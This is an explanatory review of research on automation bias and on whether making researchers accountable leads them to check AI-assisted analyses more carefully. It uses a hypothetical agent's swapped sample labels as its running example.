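# Accountability and named responsibility as remedies for automation bias in AI-assisted research

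## What is automation bias, and what does it mean to hold a researcher accountable?

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of examining and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists working with NASA studied it under that name in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring that pilots had done by eye. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, lists medicine, military work, process control and quality control among the other fields where researchers have found it.

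Scientists have reason to worry about automation bias too. An AI system can now clean a dataset, choose a statistical test, run it and draw the figure, and the person whose name goes on the paper may see only the final result. One proposed remedy is to make a named person answer for that result, on the theory that people check work more carefully before approving it if they expect to be questioned. Psychologists have tested versions of this theory, but mostly on students in flight simulators, clinicians and people doing office work. How far their findings apply to scientists analyzing data is often a matter of judgment.

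### A swapped label

Suppose a laboratory has measured gene expression (how active each of thousands of genes is) in twelve tissue samples, six from mice that received a drug and six from mice that did not. A scientist gives the files to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by writing and running its own code. The agent matches the measurements to the sample labels, runs the statistics and returns a clean table of the genes whose activity differs between the two groups. But it swaps two labels, so that one treated mouse counts as untreated and one untreated mouse as treated. The scientist must approve the table, by name, before it goes into a paper.

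The swap isn't visible in the table. Each group now holds five correct samples and one wrong one, so for any gene that the drug affects, the expected difference between the groups shrinks to 5/6 − 1/6, or two thirds, of its true size. The spread within each group also grows. Some genes that respond to the drug therefore no longer reach statistical significance and are missing from the list, which looks like an ordinary, slightly disappointing result. To catch the error, the scientist has to compare the labels that the agent used with the sample sheet, the laboratory's record of which tube came from which mouse.

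That comparison is verification, which means checking an AI output against data, code or another source that does not depend on it. Asking the agent whether the labels are right would not count, since its answer could be based on the same mistake. A sign-off is a named person's recorded statement that they checked or approve a piece of work, and a person can give one without verifying anything.

The scientist's position differs from that of most people in the research on automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, and they describe an AI that usually offers a prediction or recommendation for each case and a human who decides. An agent that runs a whole analysis gives the human a finished product, and any errors may have occurred several steps earlier. Romeo and Conti also cite an earlier review's conclusion that people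 are more likely to trust an automated system too much when it is harder to check. If that holds for data analysis, scientists are probably more exposed to automation bias than people who could quickly find evidence that contradicted the AI.

### Omission errors and commission errors

An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation even though better evidence against it is available. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments, Skitka counts two different kinds of conduct as commission errors: acting on the recommendation without checking anything else, and acting on it despite contrary signs. The difference matters for any remedy, because a scientist who never opened the sample sheet needs a reason to open it, while more checking won't help one who saw a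 mismatch there and assumed that the agent knew better.

The swapped label can lead to either error. The scientist makes an omission error if she approves the table because no warning came with it. She makes a commission error if the agent also recommends dropping a certain gene from the follow-up work and she drops it without checking the sample sheet she has at hand. Experimenters can introduce the two kinds of error separately, but in a real analysis they are mixed together.

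Automation bias can also occur without causing an error. A scientist who accepts a table without checking it shows the bias even if the table happens to be correct. Counting mistakes therefore misses part of the behaviour, so some experimenters record how people check. Kupfer's team logged how long people spent on each screen of a hiring dashboard, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. On the screens where the planted errors were visible, all three measures correlated with better choices of applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49.

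### What an imperfect monitor did to 80 students

People also miss things without computers, so a count of missed events proves little unless it is compared with the count for people who had no aid. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka's NASA report calls Study 1.

Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map for 100 events, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding, and half had only the gauges and the map. The experimenters told the students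 with the aid that it was not completely reliable and that the other instruments were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments plainly contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions; nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

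The NASA report's discussion wrongly gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six unprompted events. They missed an average of 2.44, so their accuracy was 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published paper, gives error rates on those events of 41% with the aid and 3% without it, which fits the averages. It also says students obeyed false prompts 65% of the time, which matches the average of 3.92 out of six. The NASA discussion seems to have applied this commission-error rate to the wrong events.

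The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. A student who obeyed every prompt and ignored everything else would have scored 88. Skitka remarks that people performed almost exactly at the level of the automation's reliability, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that a human in the loop will catch the machine's errors. The students caught some of those errors, but made nearly as many of their own on events where the aid was right.

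The students followed the aid even though they thought it failed more often than it did, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain their errors well. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed about 81%, and they underrated its instructions by a similar margin. Students who gave higher estimates of its rate of wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, but that may only be because people who checked the gauges saw more of the failures. The aid also didn't lighten the work. The two groups found the task equally hard, and the aided students tracked the target no better. Skitka and her co-authors attributed much of the effect to people choosing whatever took the least effort and treating the computer as an authority. Students who felt that they could off-load responsibility onto the aid also made more errors.

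Checking was easier for the students than it is for a scientist approving a table, because their gauges were on the same screen and they knew the gauges were infallible. A scientist's sample sheet sits in another file and may itself contain a mistake. But the students had less time to check, since a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds and the joystick needed constant attention, while a scientist can take an afternoon over the labels. Extra time alone may not be enough to prevent automation bias, however, because Romeo and Conti report that it also appears when people have only one task to do. The bias is also not limited to undergraduates working for course credit. In a related simulation that Aviation Today describes, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose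 a fire.

The experiment's 41% figure comes from one task and one aid, so it can't be used as a rate for research. The finding that carries over best is the comparison with people who had no aid, who missed almost none of the same events.

### Responsible, accountable, liable, identifiable

People use these words loosely, and a rule that names a responsible scientist may mean any of them. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly, whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's work to someone, with consequences. Kupfer and colleagues make much the same distinction, and add that a person can take on responsibility voluntarily, while accountability often comes from the law or an organisation. The scientist with the gene table is responsible for its labels from the moment she agrees to approve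 it. She becomes accountable when she has reason to expect a co-author, an editor or her head of department to ask how she knows the labels are right.

Legal liability is narrower and means exposure to damages or penalties that a court or regulator can impose. A scientist may have to give her colleagues a painful explanation of a swapped label without facing any legal claim. Identifiability is the degree to which others can tell who did, or failed to do, a given piece of work. A log that records who approved which file makes the scientist identifiable, but she is hardly accountable if nobody reads the log or asks about it. Conversely, twenty authors may all answer for a paper even if no outsider could tell which of them was supposed to check the labels.

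Experiments don't always separate legal duty, responsibility and accountability. In the hiring study, the short instruction meant to make people feel responsible combined all three. It cited European data-protection law, told participants that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment and that the decision was theirs, and announced questions afterwards about their reasoning. It's therefore hard to say which part explains the instruction's effect, or its lack of one.

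### Process or outcome, before or after

Accountability also differs in what a person has to answer for. Under process accountability, she must justify how she reached a decision. Under outcome accountability, others judge only whether the result was right. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, treat these as the ends of a scale, with most real systems somewhere in between. A scientist who compared every label with the sample sheet, but missed the swap because the sheet itself was wrong, has a good defence under process accountability and none under outcome accountability. One who checked nothing and happened to receive a correct table has a good defence only under outcome accountability.

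Patil and colleagues describe a dispute over process accountability. Defenders of process accountability argue that holding people to results they can't control is unfair and inefficient, because it rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. Opponents reply that process accountability becomes a ritual in which people follow the accepted steps and then plead that they did all they could. Both arguments have force in a laboratory. There is often no outcome to judge by, because the truth about a gene may take years to come out and the swapped label may never be discovered if nobody repeats the experiment. But a busy person can easily tick a box marked "labels checked" without looking.

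Patil and colleagues point out that in most laboratory experiments on process accountability, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators would regard as good, so they had to think the problem through. Institutions usually publish their procedures, and people can follow a known list without doing that thinking. Experimental evidence that process accountability improves judgment is therefore weaker support for a checklist than it first appears.

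The timing of accountability also matters. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgment. He says the kind that does, which he calls "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience," requires people to expect, before they decide, that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

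For the scientist with the gene table, this kind of accountability would mean learning before she opens the file that a colleague she respects will ask how she checked it. At that point she can still find the sample sheet. If she learns this only after approving the table, she has a position to defend, and the easiest way to defend it is to look for reasons the table must be right.

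## Do people who are held accountable make fewer automation errors?

People who are held accountable sometimes make fewer automation errors, but few experiments have tested this directly, and their results conflict. Students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a similar experiment, telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Telling students they were responsible for a hiring decision did not make them check an AI dashboard significantly more, but warning them about errors did. None of these experiments tested scientists checking an analysis.

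### Assigned accountability and felt accountability

The best-known result in favour of accountability comes from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. They again gave students a simulated flight task and an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some students knew beforehand that they would have to answer for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues, who based their own predictions on this experiment, attribute the improvement to deeper thinking and more checking. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites it as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. Neither source gives the error rates, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size. The students probably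 had plenty of room to improve, since those in the earlier monitoring study had followed almost four of six wrong instructions.

In both conditions that helped, students were accountable for the quality of their work. A scientist whose head of department asks only whether the figures will be ready by Friday is accountable for speed, and the experiment gives no reason to think that this would make her open the sample sheet. Wilkins also points out that in earlier experiments like this one, a researcher was present as an authority figure, whereas a scientist usually approves a file alone.

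The same research group ran a parallel experiment with commercial pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. According to the full report, published in 1998, the accountability the experimenters assigned had no significant effect on performance. The researchers found a difference only when they regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they had felt. Those who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

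Comparing pilots by how accountable they say they feel can't show that feeling accountable made anyone check. Suppose that ten of twenty pilots verify everything on every flight and say they feel accountable, while the other ten rarely check and don't feel accountable. Suppose also that telling pilots they are accountable has no effect. If the experimenters tell a random half of the twenty that they are accountable, each half will contain about five habitual checkers, and the two halves will make about the same number of errors. If the experimenters instead group the same pilots by feeling, all ten habitual checkers will be in one group, and that group will make far fewer errors. Checking could also cause the feeling, because a pilot who has just double-checked everything has good reason to say afterwards that he felt accountable.

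Feeling accountable may still matter. But a journal or university can only assign accountability, and assigning it to these pilots did not measurably improve their performance.

Two conference summaries from 1996 give a more favorable impression. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes concurrent experiments on students and commercial pilots. It reports that in both, participants who perceived themselves as accountable were more likely to verify the automation and made significantly fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar result for two groups in a simulated cockpit. Neither summary gives results for accountability assigned by the experimenters. The title of the Burdick paper implies that accountability reduced the bias, but the summary reports only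 a correlation with perceived accountability.

The two summaries also probably describe the same students and pilots, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Mosier and Skitka had been working on the question since at least 1994, when they published a one-page paper, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, with Heers, Marchioro and colleagues. The flight evidence on both sides therefore comes from the same group of collaborators.

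One possible reason students respond to assigned accountability when pilots don't is that pilots already answer to their airlines and to regulators, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. An established scientist, whose name is already on dozens of papers, may be in the same position. Students also feel some accountability before an experimenter assigns it. Kupfer and colleagues note that Skitka's team found responsibility hard to manipulate in a laboratory, because participants expect to be evaluated anyway. If the "unaccountable" group feels somewhat accountable, a real effect will look smaller than it is.

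The experiment with pilots also showed a problem with asking people to explain their decisions. When the pilots described how they had decided, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were not there. A scientist who has to justify the gene table three months later might sincerely recall a comparison with the sample sheet that she never made.

### Students who expected an interview

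Wilkins, then a master's student at Arizona State University, drew an unusually sharp contrast between accountable and unaccountable participants. He told half of them that a hard-drive fault had stopped any data from being recorded, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to support the story. The others read in their training slides that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview at the end. The researcher did not act as an authority figure. Wilkins analysed data from 40 of the 41 participants, 20 in each group.

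In a 16-minute game, each participant ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. Treating a patient took a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, who were in limited supply, and participants could lend staff to the agent. The agent returned favours roughly in proportion to those it received. Participants who expected an interview lent staff 13.9 times on average, compared with 9.25 times for those who thought nobody was recording. Their agents treated more patients (57.95 against 53.2), but they treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). The combined totals, 137.55 and 135.8, did not differ significantly.

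Wilkins takes the extra lending as a sign of greater engagement with the whole system, but participants may have cooperated because they guessed an interviewer would approve. The agent never gave them wrong advice, so the game can't show whether accountability prevents automation errors. It does show that expecting an interview can change how people work with a machine even with no authority figure watching, at least within a session of about 45 minutes. How long the effect lasts is unknown, which is a serious gap for a research project that takes two years.

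Puzzlingly, participants who expected an interview rated themselves slightly less prepared to justify their decisions than the others did (5.55 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale), although this difference could easily be chance. Wilkins had intended the question to measure how accountable people felt, but it may measure confidence instead, because people who are about to face an expert may become less sure of their answers.

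*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) probably reports the same experiment as Wilkins's thesis, which Chiou supervised. Both describe 40 participants, half of whom expected to justify their strategy. In both, the accountable participants shared more and had worse individual scores, the machine scored better, and preparedness and workload did not differ. The 2021 paper adds that accountable participants took longer to decide. Wilkins had listed decision speed as missing from his thesis analysis. The sample may be new, but it is safer to count the two reports as one experiment.

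Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, measured errors made with a faulty aid. Their 52 undergraduates had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others, and some students were held accountable while others were not. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among the accountable students.

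Shah and Bliss take the disappearing gap between the two versions of the aid as a sign that accountability can offset the harm done by unreliable automation, and it may well be. A student who always obeyed the aid would be wrong 40% of the time with the worse version and 20% with the better one, while a student who judged every target for herself would do equally well with either. We would therefore expect the gap to disappear if accountable students relied less on the aid.

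But they could have done that either by checking each recommendation or by ignoring the aid altogether, which would mean losing its good advice too. The gap could even close because accountable students with the better aid got worse. The result also needs to be repeated before anyone bases a rule on it, because the 52 students were spread over four combinations of reliability and accountability, or about 13 in each if the groups were equal.

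If accountability helps mainly by making people rely less on a poor aid, it will help most where they can tell that the aid is poor. Scientists rarely know whether an AI agent is right 60% or 80% of the time on the kind of analysis in front of them, and the table with the swapped labels looks no worse than a correct one.

### A statement of responsibility against a warning

Of the completed experiments, Kupfer's hiring study comes closest to testing a sentence that an institution might put in a policy. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard's ratings contained three deliberate errors. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had failed to recognise an Austrian academic title.

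All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. For 32 of them, the researchers added the statement of legal duty and personal responsibility, which also said that questions would follow. For another 33, they added an explanation of how the AI calculated its ratings, a warning that similar systems had made errors, and an instruction to check all relevant information. The remaining 28 read only the description. Both longer texts included an instruction to verify the ratings and differed mainly in the reason given for it.

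In the first task, the dashboard's logs showed that people with the warning opened an average of 15.18 detailed pages about applicants, against 8.32 in the control group. People with the responsibility statement opened 10.47, which was not significantly more than the control group. Even so, they agreed more strongly than the others, on a five-point scale, that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data-protection law (3.50, against 2.64 in the control group).

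The evidence does not rule out an effect of stating responsibility. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on detailed pages runs from 3.90 fewer to 8.20 more, which includes the warning's effect of 6.86 more pages. Kupfer and colleagues compared each group's checking with the control group's and report no direct test of the warning against the responsibility statement. They also removed four people for answering unusually fast in both tasks. This is a common precaution against careless participants, but the fastest participants may be the ones of most interest in a study of automation bias.

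The warning did not lead to better choices, but the averages in all three groups were between 4.10 and 4.46 correct applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. People who read the warning also did not always do their extra checking where it could help. In the second job, they spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot (32 seconds against 15), but the planted errors were visible only on other pages. In both tasks, they spent less time than the control group on the applicants' overview pages, where a careful reader could find the errors, though the difference was not significant.

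Even so, they rated their decisions more highly than the control group did. Two of the four rating questions were about whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard, so the higher score may partly reflect effort. A scientist who spends an hour rereading the agent's code without opening the sample sheet could feel similarly reassured.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their responsibility statement may have failed because it held people accountable for the outcome of their decision rather than the process of making it. This explanation is consistent with a wider body of accountability research. But the statement also said that participants would be asked about their reasoning, which is closer to process accountability, so the result can't show whether the explanation is correct.

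### Trials with newer AI

Kupfer's dashboard was a prototype with fixed ratings, and the aids in the older experiments were simpler still. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered randomised trial of how people use an AI forecasting tool. It is due to end in December 2027. Participants recruited online will predict product demand from two numerical features. The researchers plan five groups of about 80 people, four of which will receive the AI's forecasts. They will vary how much reason participants have to trust the tool and whether responsibility for its errors lies with the participant or with an outside analytics team that monitors and corrects the tool.

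The main measure is weight on advice, or how far people move from their own first forecast towards the AI's:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (AI forecast − initial forecast)

Someone who first predicts sales of 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight on advice of 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure. Relying less on the AI is not an improvement if it is usually right, so Dharanikota and Ilango will also measure how far the final forecasts fall from true demand. The two measures together should show whether people held accountable for the AI's errors use it better or just use it less, a question Shah and Bliss left open.

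A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will split accountability into liability (who bears the blame), auditability (whether someone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output). Kupfer's statement combined several such elements. The new experiment could therefore help an institution decide whether to name someone to blame, inspect people's work or let them dispute the AI's output.

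Dharanikota and Ilango say that they specified their plan before collecting data, but they registered it on 30 March 2026 and give 10 January as the start of the intervention. They will need to clarify when they began collecting data.

Their participants also make their own forecast before seeing the AI's. The scientist with the gene table has no answer of her own to compare with the agent's. She could work out answers for a few genes by hand, but she used the agent to avoid that work.

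In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe another randomised design, for decisions in public organisations. In an earlier survey experiment, they had found that Dutch participants followed algorithmic advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. They planned to repeat the experiment, making some participants accountable before they decided, but their conference abstract gives no results. Scientists might be selective in a similar way, for example by accepting a gene list that supports their hypothesis without checking it and checking only the one that doesn't.

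### The experiments side by side

The table leaves out the Busuioc and Alon-Barkat design and the 1996 summaries, which probably describe experiments already in the table. The warning in the hiring study did not make anyone accountable, but it is a useful comparison.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) | Students in a flight simulation | Accountability for overall performance or decision accuracy | Automation errors and checking | Less automation bias with either kind |
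| Pilot experiment (1998) | Commercial pilots | Assigned accountability | Automation errors and double-checking | No significant effect of assignment; pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors |
| Shah and Bliss | 52 undergraduates | Accountability; aid 60% or 80% reliable | Identification errors | More errors with the 60% aid, except among accountable students |
| Wilkins; León and colleagues | 40 people, probably the same ones in both reports | Expected interview, or belief that nobody was recording | Staff lent; patients treated jointly | 13.9 against 9.25 loans; 137.55 against 135.8 patients (not significant) |
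| Kupfer and colleagues, responsibility statement | 32, against 28 controls | Legal duty, responsibility and expected questions | Detailed pages opened in task 1; correct choices out of 5 in tasks 1 and 2 | 10.47 against 8.32 pages (not significant); 4.16 against 4.10 and 4.19 against 4.46 choices (not significant) |
| Kupfer and colleagues, error warning | 33, against 28 controls | Warning about AI errors | Same measures | 15.18 against 8.32 pages (p = 0.03); 4.39 against 4.10 and 4.39 against 4.46 choices (not significant) |
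| Dharanikota and Ilango | About 400 planned in each of two experiments | Responsibility for AI errors; reasons to trust the AI | Weight on advice; forecast error | Ongoing |

### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

The two kinds of commission error that Skitka describes resemble the weak and strong forms of automation bias distinguished in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). In the weak form, a person follows a system's cue, or lack of one, without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, while in the strong form the person follows the system despite being aware of that evidence. The paper associates the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference, in which a person gives the machine's output more authority than the other evidence.

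One of their examples from the 2003 Iraq War seems to fit the strong form. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its automated threat classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

Accountability should reduce weak automation bias, because a scientist who expects questions about the labels has a reason to look at them. It should help less with the strong form. If she sees the mismatch and concludes that the agent must have corrected a clerical error, she may feel well prepared for the questions, because she can explain why she trusted the agent.

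How much accountability can achieve therefore depends on which form is more common, and the evidence on that varies with the task. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's team, in its 2000 experiment, found only a weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions than people. In the team's earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted compliance with recommendations that contradicted the available information. Participants in that work could easily see all the relevant information, so they needed little vigilance to find it. Skitka's team concluded that when evidence is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter more than belief in the computer's judgment.

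If that is right, accountability worked in 2000 in a setting where failing to look was a large part of the problem. The sample sheet is in a separate file, so a scientist could likewise fail to look at it, and this is the best argument for expecting accountability to help. The argument is weaker when an agent displays the mismatch beside its results and explains it away. The scientist then already has the evidence, and what she does next depends more on how far she trusts the explanation.

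Deferring to the agent isn't always a mistake, since it may have good reason to correct the sample sheet. To find out, the scientist needs a third source, such as the labels on the tubes.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. For example, a scientist might have one afternoon to approve an analysis that would take a week to verify, and holding her accountable would not give her more time.

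The completed experiments don't separate the two forms of bias well enough to show which one accountability reduces. Kupfer's logs came close because they recorded which pages people opened, but the analysis relates the amount of checking to the number of good choices and doesn't single out people who opened the page showing that an applicant was overrated and then chose that applicant anyway. A simple test with scientists could separate the two forms. The experimenters would swap two labels in an AI-assisted analysis, tell a random half of the scientists beforehand that a colleague would question them about their checks, and record who opened the sample sheet and what they did about the mismatch.

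## Which kinds of accountability make people check more carefully?

Accountability is most likely to make people think carefully when they learn of it early, have no position to defend yet and don't know what answer the person they answer to would like. People tend to defend a position they have already taken and to lean toward views they know that person holds. It's less clear whether that person should ask about the method or look only at the result. Small bonuses for accuracy have done little. Most of this evidence comes from experiments on opinions, personality judgments and forecasts, in which participants had no AI output to check.

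### Three responses to the same demand

By the 1980s, some experiments had found that accountability made people more thoughtful, while others had found that it made them defensive or eager to please. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, proposed that all three findings were right and that people's response depends on the situation. People who don't know their audience's views try to anticipate its objections, while those who do know them save effort by shifting their own views towards the audience's. People who have already committed themselves to a position spend most of their effort justifying it, which the paper calls defensive bolstering.

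To test this, the researchers asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some were told their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about that participant's politics, while others knew that the participant was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a set of scales, and half marked their position first.

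Trained scorers then rated the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side of the issue, 3 meant the writer saw at least two sides, and 5 meant the writer also explained how they fitted together.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
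| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability to a stranger made people's thinking more complex when they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and less complex when they took a position first. People who wrote their thoughts first also shifted their positions toward the views of the person they expected to answer to. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, they averaged 4.80 if they were anonymous, about 5.5 if they expected a liberal and about 4.4 if they expected a conservative. People who marked their position first hardly shifted, which surprised the researchers, who had expected conformity to be more or less automatic.

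In both halves of the experiment, accountable participants knew before they took a position that they would have to justify themselves. So early notice wasn't enough by itself. Suppose the scientist with the gene table hears on Monday that a colleague will ask how she checked it. On Tuesday she tells her co-authors that the drug affects fewer genes than they hoped, and on Wednesday she opens the sample sheet. She had plenty of warning, but by then she has a result to defend. Tetlock, quoted in Government Executive, describes this state as one where "you really hunker down and raise the defenses."

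The effects were modest, however. Even the most thoughtful group averaged 2.05, well below the score for seeing two sides of an issue. The death penalty question also has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether more complex thinking led to better judgments.

An earlier experiment, *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), used a task that did have correct answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and predicted the same people's answers to 16 more. Participants who learned before seeing the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and judged better how far to trust their predictions. Those who learned it only after seeing the answers did worse on all three. They had not yet made any predictions,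 but they had probably formed an impression, which may explain why they did worse. A scientist who reads through a clean table of genes before learning that she will have to answer questions about it may be in a similar position, although she can still go back to the sample sheet.

The other two responses also appear when people have more at stake than in a conversation about politics. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which people decided whether to put more resources into a failing policy. They were most likely to do so when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A postdoctoral researcher near the end of a contract, with a doubtful supervisor, may be in a similar position. *Do the Right Thing* reports conformity in a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise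 whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

A sample label is a matter of fact, so a scientist can't change her view of it to please a supervisor the way a participant could move towards a liberal's view on tuition fees. But she can change how carefully she checks. If her supervisor hopes for a long list of affected genes, she may check a short list three times but not check a long one.

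### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Their conditions for hard, self-critical thinking include early notice that people will be held accountable and an audience whose views are unknown, both of which Tetlock later stressed to Government Executive. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgment than in the conclusion, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask.

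Each condition removes a way to avoid careful checking. People can't simply agree with an audience whose views they don't know. They can't satisfy a well-informed audience with an explanation that is merely plausible, and they gain little by being quick or agreeable if the audience wants accuracy. Legitimacy matters because people who think the questioner has no right to ask may put their energy into resenting the question rather than checking.

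A colleague from another laboratory would meet all the conditions if she understood how tissue samples get mixed up, had no stake in the drug and asked how the scientist matched the labels, and if the scientist knew before opening the table that she would ask. Many of the people scientists answer to would not meet them. A co-author who wants the paper out has a known view. An administrator who files the sign-off may not know what a sample sheet is. A reviewer may be well informed and interested in accuracy, but usually gets involved after the authors have written their conclusions.

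Accountability is not guaranteed to help on balance. Hall (2015) lists studies that link it to more age stereotyping, squandered resources and flawed performance evaluations. A National Academies text on analysts adds that audiences differ in how far they tolerate dissent and how strongly they react to failure. Both could matter in a laboratory. If a group leader responds furiously to an admitted mistake, group members have good reason to hide future ones.

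### Asking about the method or judging the result

A good deal of laboratory research supports Lerner and Tetlock's preference for questions about process. Researchers often cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) for the claim that judging people only by outcomes makes their thinking less complex. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which may add pressure but doesn't tell him how to swing. Their participants judged other people's attitudes, a task in which following good practice is fairly reliably rewarded. Like most such experiments, theirs gave participants little time to learn from their own results.

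In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes or both. The volunteers spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They all took the same forecasting training beforehand.

Forecasters under outcome accountability were told to be accurate by whatever method they liked, and received a score each time a question was settled, about three times a month. Those under process accountability received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score was based on behaviors that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from trained raters, who judged how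 useful those explanations were. These forecasters knew roughly how the score worked but not its exact components.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the option that came true and 0 for the others, so 0 is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)², or 0.125. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. Outcome accountability did best at 0.28, followed by the combination at 0.30 and process accountability at 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.28 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 63%, and 0.33 corresponds to about 59%. The gap grew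 over the ten months.

Forecasters who were not accountable at all scored 0.41, but this comparison is much weaker. They received no feedback, so the accountable forecasters may have done better partly because they could learn from their mistakes. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers assigned people to this group at random, and says the group was not well matched with the others. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, since an untrained group under outcome accountability scored 0.27.

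Process accountability did have one clear advantage. Forecasters who had to defend their reasoning wrote explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately. A scientist's note on how she matched the labels could similarly help whoever repeats her analysis, even if writing it didn't improve her own work.

This tournament doesn't show that universities should judge scientists by results. Outcome accountability worked there because forecasters learned the right answer on a known date and could adjust. A scientist whose swapped label is never discovered can't improve by trial and error. Chang and colleagues also say that they had only one chance to design each system, and that a defender of process accountability could fairly call their version weak. Counting links and updates does reward activity that is easy to produce, as would counting how many times a scientist opened the sample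 sheet.

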